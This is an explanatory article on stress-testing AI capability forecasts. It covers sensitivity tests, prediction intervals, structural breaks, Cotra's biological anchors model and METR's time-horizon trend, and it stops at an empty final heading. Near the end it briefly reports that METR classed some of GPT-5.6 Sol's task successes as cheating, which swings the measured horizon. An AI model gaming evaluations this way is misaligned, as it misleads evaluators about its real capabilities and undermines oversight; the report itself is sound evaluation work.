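# Stress-testing forecasts of AI capability when the pace of progress changes

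## Baselines, sensitivity tests, probability ranges and changing processes

AI capability forecasts estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI companies use these forecasts, which have changed a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had given 2060.

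Forecasters usually start from a capability trajectory, the past and projected path of some measure of AI ability. They extend the trend, vary their assumptions and put a probability range around the result. These tools work best when the process that produced the past data continues unchanged, but in AI that process has changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the pace changed in 2024, and METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found another change from late 2025. People who rely on forecasts therefore have reason to ask whether the usual tests would have warned of these changes.

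### Extending a trend and varying it

A baseline projection is the forecast that follows if the current trend or the forecaster's central assumptions continue. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it completes, at a stated success rate, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. How long until the horizon reaches 2,048 hours, roughly a working year? The ratio is 128, or two to the seventh power, so the horizon has to double seven times. If each doubling takes four months, that makes 28 months. In general:

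months needed = d × log₂(H / h₀)

where d is the doubling time in months, h₀ the present horizon and H the target.

A sensitivity test changes one or more inputs of a forecast to see how far the result moves. With a doubling time of seven months, the system needs 49 months to reach the target, and with three months it needs 21. The spread looks larger if the forecaster fixes the date instead of the target. After 28 months, the horizon is 256 hours with seven-month doublings, 2,048 hours with four-month doublings and about 10,300 hours with three-month doublings. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time. But all three runs assume that the doubling time stays constant, so they don't test how the result would change under a different formula.

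Modellers commonly change one input at a time and hold the rest at their baseline values. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, object that this is an inefficient way to explore a model, and even the toy example supports their objection. Changing only the present horizon, which might really be 8 hours, adds one doubling, or four months. Changing only the doubling time, from four months to seven, adds 21 months. Together these add up to 25 months, but changing both inputs at once gives eight doublings of seven months each, or 56 months, which is 28 more than the baseline.

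Three months hardly matter here, but the problem grows with the number of inputs. Runs that change one input at a time all stay inside the largest ball that fits in the box of possible input values. With two inputs, that ball is a circle covering 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only about 0.25% of the box. Tarantola and Saltelli, who both worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend varying all the inputs together across their plausible ranges. Modellers can then work out how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each input, which is how the centre's page *Global Sensitivity Analysis* defines sensitivity analysis.

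### What a probability range covers

A probability range is an interval that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, given the model behind it. A forecaster who is 90% confident that the doubling time lies between three and seven months, and sure of everything else, has a 90% range of 21 to 49 months for the 2,048-hour date. When many inputs are uncertain, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions and take the range from the results.

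Charts of a fitted trend may carry either of two intervals, and it is easy to take one for the other. A confidence interval is about the line: it shows where the true average trend could plausibly lie, given the data. A prediction interval is about the next data point, so it also has to allow for the scatter of individual results around the line. Course notes from McGill University give the half-widths as

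confidence interval: t × √(σ²H)

prediction interval: t × √(σ²(1 + H))

Here σ² is the variance of the scatter, and t is a multiplier that depends on the chosen probability and the number of observations. H shrinks as data accumulate and grows as the forecast date moves away from the middle of the data. The extra 1 accounts for the new observation's own scatter. With enough data, the confidence interval at a given date narrows towards zero width, but the prediction interval still has to include that scatter.

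For example, suppose 24 monthly readings of the time horizon are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time makes a straight line, and scatter around that line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. In the middle of the data, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 doublings and the prediction interval about ±1.1. By 28 months after the last reading, they widen to about ±1.2 and ±1.6.

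If the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven just after the last reading, the system will have gone through four doublings by month 28 instead of seven. That shortfall of three is far outside the ±1.6 range. The forecaster's arithmetic was correct, but the formula gives the right width only if the fitted line continues to hold.

Statisticians have long known that prediction intervals are too narrow in practice. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) reports that analysts typically find more than 5% of later observations outside their 95% intervals. Possible reasons include errors that violate the model's assumptions, parameters that must be estimated, a wrongly chosen model and a model that changes over time. Chatfield expects parameter estimation to do less harm than uncertainty about the model's structure, except perhaps in series of fewer than about 50 observations. Many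 time-series intervals leave out even parameter uncertainty, because the standard methods usually allow only for random individual errors, according to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016).

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form one takes as given, such as whether the doubling time is four months or seven. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, such as whether there is a constant doubling time at all. Even two models with the same average growth can give different forecast ranges. If readings scatter around a fixed line, a low reading one month does not affect the next. If each month's shock is permanent, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the number of months ahead. A short series may not be enough to tell which model is right.

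*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) reconstructs a forecast of world oil prices that missed badly. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to make the forecast. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, and their final report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives about $39 a barrel for 1986, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The group had concluded that most of the uncertainty was over how fast prices would rise, not whether they would, much as the three runs above differ only in speed.

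That range reflected disagreement among ten models, but it failed because all ten used the same scenario. Anyone who relied on it gave no weight to the other eleven scenarios, one of which looked rather like what happened. Analysts normally report only the uncertainty that remains after they have chosen a single model. Chatfield, discussing Draper's later analysis of the same case, puts this at only about 20% of the total variance.

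### Stationary series and structural breaks

OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties, such as its average and variability, do not depend on when it is observed. A steadily rising series is not stationary, because its average keeps going up, but the changes from one observation to the next may be stationary. In the textbook's example, Google's share price wandered in 2015, while its daily changes looked like random noise around a stable average.

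The same method works on AI trends. If the time horizon doubles every four months, its base-2 logarithm rises by an average of 0.25 a month throughout the series. The growth rate is stationary even though the level is not, so a forecaster can predict that the average monthly increase will stay at 0.25. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* notes that most statistical forecasting methods assume that some transformation of this kind will make a series approximately stationary.

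Forecasting is hard when the growth rate changes. In the sense that matters most for AI forecasts, a non-stationary process is one whose rules change over time, including the growth rate that transforming the data was supposed to hold steady. A structural break is a lasting change in those rules, such as a jump in the growth rate.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks are the main cause of failed economic forecasts, and that a wrong model does surprisingly little harm without one. If the world is stationary, influences that the forecaster left out average to zero, and the model predicts about as well as it fitted the past. But if the average of the series shifts, even a model that was exactly right about the past produces forecasts that all miss in the same direction, by the size of the shift, until someone re-estimates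 it. Changes that don't affect the average only make the forecasts noisier.

When the doubling time in the example lengthens from four months to seven, the average monthly step drops from 1/4 of a doubling to 1/7. Each month's forecast of growth is then too high by 3/28, or about 0.11 doublings, and over 28 months these errors add up to the three missing doublings. The change is hard to see at first because the accumulated shortfall takes about five months to match the ordinary scatter of a single reading. Formal tests for breaks also need data from after the break.

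The outcome can still fall within the forecast range after a break. If the first two doublings take seven months each and the other five take four, the system reaches 2,048 hours in month 34, well within the range of 21 to 49 months. The forecaster would have been about right on the date but wrong about the path. If doublings instead take four months for the first year and twelve months after that, the system reaches 2,048 hours in month 60, outside the range.

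### Why the pace of AI progress may change

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment, scaling and improvement will continue on their current trajectory, though they note that this is not certain. Their review synthesises existing work rather than reporting new measurements, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked. Their list of causes is therefore best read as informed judgement.

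Growth in computing power and spending is the first process to consider, because every baseline already includes it. The review cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. A trend fitted to data from that period includes the effect of this growth even if the forecaster doesn't mention it. The growth could speed up if investment surges or slow down if credit tightens or chips run short, and no company can multiply its budget every year indefinitely.

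The effects of new training methods are harder to interpret. A better method might raise every later model by, say, two doublings without changing the growth rate, or it might shorten every later doubling. These possibilities lead to very different futures, but they can look identical after two or three model releases.

AI progress can continue at full speed until data or electricity runs short. In that case, past progress shows no sign of the slowdown, and extrapolating the trend misses it.

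If better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, each doubling may instead take less time than the one before. Sarma and colleagues treat the degree to which AI research is automated as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They note that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". They suggest that longer timelines would need revision if AI systems automated more than half of AI research.

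People may also slow progress deliberately. Companies may hold back, the public may turn against the technology, or governments may regulate it. A forecast can affect its own accuracy, since a government alarmed by a projection may act to prevent it from coming true.

Several of these causes can operate at once and partly cancel out, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is weaker evidence of a steady process than it looks. For example, rising spending may have offset harder research problems, in which case the line would bend once spending levelled off.

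### Testing a forecast and testing a plan

A stress test runs a forecast or a plan under deliberately severe but plausible assumptions to see where it fails. The term is familiar from banking, where the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, counts sensitivity analysis as one form of stress testing in its guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026). It still helps to keep the terms apart, because a sensitivity test can measure how far a result moves under changes too mild for a stress test.

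A stress test can reveal a failure in either a forecast or a plan built on it. Stress-testing a forecast means changing the underlying process and checking whether the stated range still contains the outcome. In one such test, the doubling time lengthened from four months to seven, and the outcome fell outside the prediction interval. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential AI models routinely in this way, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens.

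Bank supervisors use scenarios to test plans. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* pairs a baseline close to the average of private forecasts with a "severely adverse" scenario, in which US unemployment climbs to 10%, share prices fall about 58% and house prices fall 30%. The Federal Reserve says neither scenario is its forecast. It can test whether large banks would have enough capital to keep lending in the recession without knowing how likely the recession is.

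Suppose a government agency needs 36 months to prepare for AI systems with a working-year time horizon, which is seven doublings away. Its plan works if each doubling takes seven months, which allows 49 months, but fails if each takes four, which allows 28. The agency can also run what the Basel Committee calls a reverse stress test, which starts from the failure and looks for the conditions that would produce it. Thirty-six months divided by seven doublings is about 5.1 months, so the plan fails if doublings average less than that, whether the pace stays steady, accelerates or changes abruptly partway through. The agency can find this threshold without choosing a model of AI progress.

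Past data may be a poor guide to how severe such a test should be. The Basel Committee allows for scenarios with no historical precedent when the record contains no severe crisis, and the record of modern AI is short. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends judging AI strategies across several plausible futures. It sees this as a complement to forecasting because most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone then has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

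## Cotra's biological anchors model and how its ranges held up

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast of when AI would transform the world economy, with a probability for each year up to 2100. For several years, most arguments about AI timelines started from her model. Enough time has passed to check some of its inputs against what happened, though AI has not yet transformed the economy.

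Cotra defines transformative AI as software whose impact matches that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Filan, she takes this to mean growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether such AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, because the answer would affect how much it spent on AI risk.

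### How much computation training would take

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford the computation to train a single transformative model. She measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much a transformative model would take, so Cotra based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and its evolution, her "biological anchors".

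The brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate counts each firing as roughly one operation, which makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's (cameras are still worse than eyes in several ways), so she assumes that a transformative model of 2020 design would need ten times as much. That is only the cost of running the model. For training, she uses

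training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs while processing as much data as a person takes in in one second. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and K and α describe how the need for data grows with P. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds' worth of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback on whether a sentence is grammatical comes almost at once, while feedback on how well a company is run might take years. A horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more computation. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

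She therefore split the brain-based estimate into three and added three other comparisons. The weights below come from *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and the medians come from Cotra and from Epoch AI's guide to her model.

| Anchor | What training is compared with | Weight | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
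| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Medium horizon | The same, 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | The same, 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

Some of these figures are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, as if every animal were a nematode worm. She reserves the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

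### When a developer could afford it

In Cotra's model, three trends determine when a developer can afford the computation needed for training. The price of computation halves every two and a half years until it is a million times lower. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest national economy. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

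In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. In the model, that cost falls over time and the budget for training grows. The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that a developer could afford by then. Cotra's central run gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about 78% by 2100. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might get in the way, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

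Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. The conservative version, for example, assumes the largest training run of 2025 will cost $300 million instead of $1 billion. The median can shift considerably when other people rerun the model with their own assumptions. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model, and gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute. His best guess gave a median of 2036, and his aggressive run gave 2032.

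Hadshar (2023) got much later dates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She and the Forecasting Research Institute took inputs from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median inputs gave a date of about 2090, their most aggressive about 2065, and their most conservative after 2100. The superforecasters had not endorsed the model, and the questions they answered only approximated its inputs.

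### Davidson's extension

In Cotra's model, the trends run at the same speed however capable AI becomes. The researcher Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in 2023 with a model in which AI speeds up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of the tasks people are paid for. In his central estimate, a hundredfold increase takes AI from 1% of tasks to 20%, and a further ten-thousandfold increase takes it to 100%. Automated research then improves chips and algorithms faster, and investors who see what AI can do put in more money, so effective compute grows faster still. This feedback loop changes the form of the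 model, which adjusting Cotra's numbers would not have done.

### Scoring the growth rates

In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) compared Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements, and Alexander also applied the comparison to Cotra. The table gives growth as a yearly multiple, with Cotra's doubling times converted to match.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson, at the start | Later measurements |
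|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | very slow growth | 1.35–1.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7–12 |

The spending row is unfair to Cotra because her figure of 1.4 applies only from 2025, while the measurements mostly cover earlier years, when she expected a rapid rise. Alexander thinks she and Davidson came close on both spending and prices. He puts their expected growth in effective compute at 3.6 a year, which makes the overall error smaller. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, which also added to the total.

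Alexander finds that the estimate for algorithmic progress was furthest off, since the assumed rate was 30% a year and the measured rate was 200%. Crox's figures suggest a second large error in Davidson's model, which had raw computation growing 1.9-fold a year when the measured growth was four- to fivefold. The measurement of algorithmic progress is less certain than the others. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch AI overestimates it, and uses only 1.5-fold a year in a conservative scenario.

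If the measured rate is right, it was well outside the range in Cotra's central run. Threefold yearly progress halves the computation needed every seven or eight months, while her halving times ranged from 24 to 42 months. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this because she expected faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than towards transformative AI. But even the unadjusted figure amounts to only 1.7-fold progress a year, which would have closed less than a third of the gap between her assumption and the measured rate on a logarithmic scale. Alexander says later research found that the apparent pace varies tenfold between tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

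Other people's tests also missed the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn's aggressive run assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 12 to 16 months, and the superforecasters' median doubling time was 19 months.

Cotra's error doesn't show that the pace of progress changed. Algorithms for the most advanced models may have been improving at the higher rate all along, in which case her estimate of that rate was wrong from the start. Alexander sees a bend around 2024 in the length of tasks AI can complete, but Cotra's model didn't measure task length, and he doubts the bend explains much of her error.

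Crox also reran Davidson's model, whose interactive version had originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. The new growth rates alone brought that forward to late 2034. Crox then lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, judging that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown as costs rise, Crox settled on about 2030.

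Alexander credits the corrected growth rates with the whole move to 2030, but in Crox's runs they account for only five or six years of it. The rest comes from the lower requirement, which Crox calls the more debatable change.

### Whether the wide range did its job

Cotra's forecast has a reasonable defence. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in his Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful, even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Cotra was open about its weak points. She called her estimates "very much in flux" when she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and wrote in the report itself that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The forecast also served its immediate purpose by supporting Open Philanthropy's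 earlier suspicion that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

The range itself has held up less well. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, it will fall just outside the central 80% of Cotra's distribution, which starts in 2031 and ends after 2100. The range's width would then be hard to use as a defense, since it would have missed despite covering most of a century. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) similarly argues that a requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates by much.

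The bigger problem is where the width came from. Almost all of it reflected doubt about how much computation training would take. Hobbhahn pointed out that the price and algorithm trends entered the model as fixed values, where he would have used distributions that change over time. A simplified version, without caps or feedback, shows why this matters:

years needed = G / log₁₀(g)

Here G is the gap between the computation needed and the computation affordable, in orders of magnitude, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 30 years from 2020 at 2.5-fold yearly growth and 11 years at twelvefold growth. If the gap could be anywhere from nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, a millionfold uncertainty, it closes between 2043 and 2058 at the slower rate and between 2028 and 2034 at the faster one, so the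 two ranges don't overlap.

Cotra's full distribution was wider and gave about an 8% chance to the years before 2030. But because the model fixed the growth rates, it could produce an early date only if the training requirement was low, which she thought unlikely. It did not allow for faster growth, which Alexander and Crox now consider a plausible way to arrive at a date of 2030.

In the 2021 interview, Filan asked Cotra whether error from the model being wrong was larger or smaller than the uncertainty inside it. She thought it was smaller, because the uncertainty inside the model spanned 22 orders of magnitude. Her answer barely allowed for a third possibility, that the model contained a badly wrong number with no range around it.

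Trying different inputs didn't reliably expose the problem either. In his earlier review, Alexander changed the anchor weights, the spending cap, economic growth, the price trend and the algorithm trend at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes moved the date earlier and others moved it later, so they partly cancelled out. Even his revised halving time for algorithms, 18 months, was more than twice as long as the one later measured.

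Asking more people for inputs produced worse estimates. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, with spending doubling only every 8.4 years after that. Hadshar found that actual spending had passed their 2024 figure by mid-2023, and that the price of computation was outside their 90% interval. They made their forecasts about two years after Cotra made hers, and had more data. Cotra, by contrast, shortened her own median to 2040 in August 2022.

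All of this scoring concerns the model's inputs, because transformative AI as Cotra defined it has not arrived. Alexander judges her median against today's forecasts, and Crox's 2030 is also a forecast. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether stated probabilities match how often things happen. If the economy starts doubling every two and a half years around 2050, Cotra will have been right about the date even though her growth rates for the inputs were far too low. That could happen if training took more computation than she expected or if businesses were slow to adopt the result.

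## METR's time-horizon trend as a baseline projection

The trend METR published in March 2025 is easier to check than Cotra's forecast because it tracks something AI systems can already do, and each new model adds a data point. It is also a very simple baseline projection, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project and others build their timeline forecasts on it.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

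METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete because, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. The longest takes about 30 hours. A computer can score all of them.

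METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

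p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t. The parameters h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and a little over a third of four-hour tasks.

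The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and an AI usually spends much less time on them. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of running results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

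The last step is a straight-line regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date:

log₂ h = a + b × date

doubling time = 1 / b

METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the exponential growth in horizons is a finding from the data rather than an assumption built into the measurement.

### The seven-month result and its checks

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025.

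Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend's slope than in any single model's horizon. If the eight-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every capable model's measured horizon will be too long, but comparing models cancels much of that shared error. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

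The slope changed little under most of the paper's checks. With 80% success as the standard, the doubling time was 204 days. Weighting the tasks differently had little effect, and an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

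The slope did change when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the human times explain the difference. Annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need, and their estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks. That would make weaker models' horizons too short and the trend line too steep. An error in task lengths can therefore leave the doubling time unchanged if it scales every task by the same factor, but not if that factor varies with task length.

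Kwa and colleagues also extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from two things the interval left out, future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work. o3 already lay significantly above the line, which hinted at a change in the trend. Extending the 2024–2025 trend alone would have moved the date up to 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on only seven models.

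### New tasks and a faster recent trend

In January 2026 METR changed the task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 73 were new, and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer (31 instead of 14). METR re-estimated 14 models and compared the doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
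| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the earliest points in the new tasks' trend since 2019 come from results on the old tasks.

The new tasks steepened the recent trend by lowering the estimated time horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A line through these two models gives a doubling time of 159 days on the old tasks and 109 days on the new ones, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

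GPT-4's estimate may be especially fragile. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate greatly changes the task length at which it is estimated to succeed 50% of the time. Several models from 2023 and 2024 have horizons in that range, and the recent trend starts from them. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they conclude that a rise from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both cover the same distance on METR's chart.

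The longest tasks are also a weakness, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Kwa's note mentions a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are consistently too high or too low.

A later starting date has a larger effect than the new tasks. If the horizon had grown at one constant rate, starting later would make the slope noisier but would not push it in a particular direction. Instead, the doubling time falls by more than half. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a milder version of the same pattern, with doublings every 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A short recent period contains few models, however, and anyone who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can pick the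 one with the steepest line. Formal tests have to allow for this, including those in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*

Even if the faster pace is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies had been increasing their spending on this training from a low base. The commentary predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

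The forecast depends heavily on the trend's starting date. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, about five doublings short of a working month. AI would reach that mark in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. The earliest and latest dates are almost a year and a half apart, and resampling tasks within any one of the three trends would not reveal that gap.

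### The top of the scale

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails enough long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique written when METR used its original task set, shows how few tasks can determine the estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. By the critique's count, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most.

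The longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the uncertainty only briefly. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate on the old task set to 2.3 times on the new one. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the post-2023 pace.

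In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it added a warning to its results page that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The upper limits of both intervals lie well beyond the longest task, so they depend on the fitted curve holding at lengths where nobody has tested it. The narrower interval is therefore not a sign of better data.

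Still, these estimates allow a rough test of the three trends. The table starts from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes on the new tasks in April 2025 and extends it at each trend's pace.

| Doubling time | Early February 2026 | Early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5.4 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 131 days | 9.6 hours | 15.7 hours |
| 89 days | 20 hours | 42 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (5–66) | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

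The original seven-month pace is barely inside the February interval and falls below the May interval. The post-2023 pace is close to both central estimates, but the fastest pace is also inside both intervals. METR's data could show by then that the original baseline was too slow, but not by how much.

Forecasters who had allowed for some acceleration also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had passed that 20th percentile by May.

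By the summer, the scoring rules affected the measured time horizon more than the differences between models did. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that some of its successes involved what METR classed as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the longest task.

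METR's latest measurements, from 20 November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Longer tasks remove the old ceiling but again make it hard to compare new results with earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that difficulty need not keep rising with length as it did on the existing tasks. If difficulty levels off or climbs more steeply beyond 30 hours, the trend's slope will change for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress.

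### Whether a plateau fits as well

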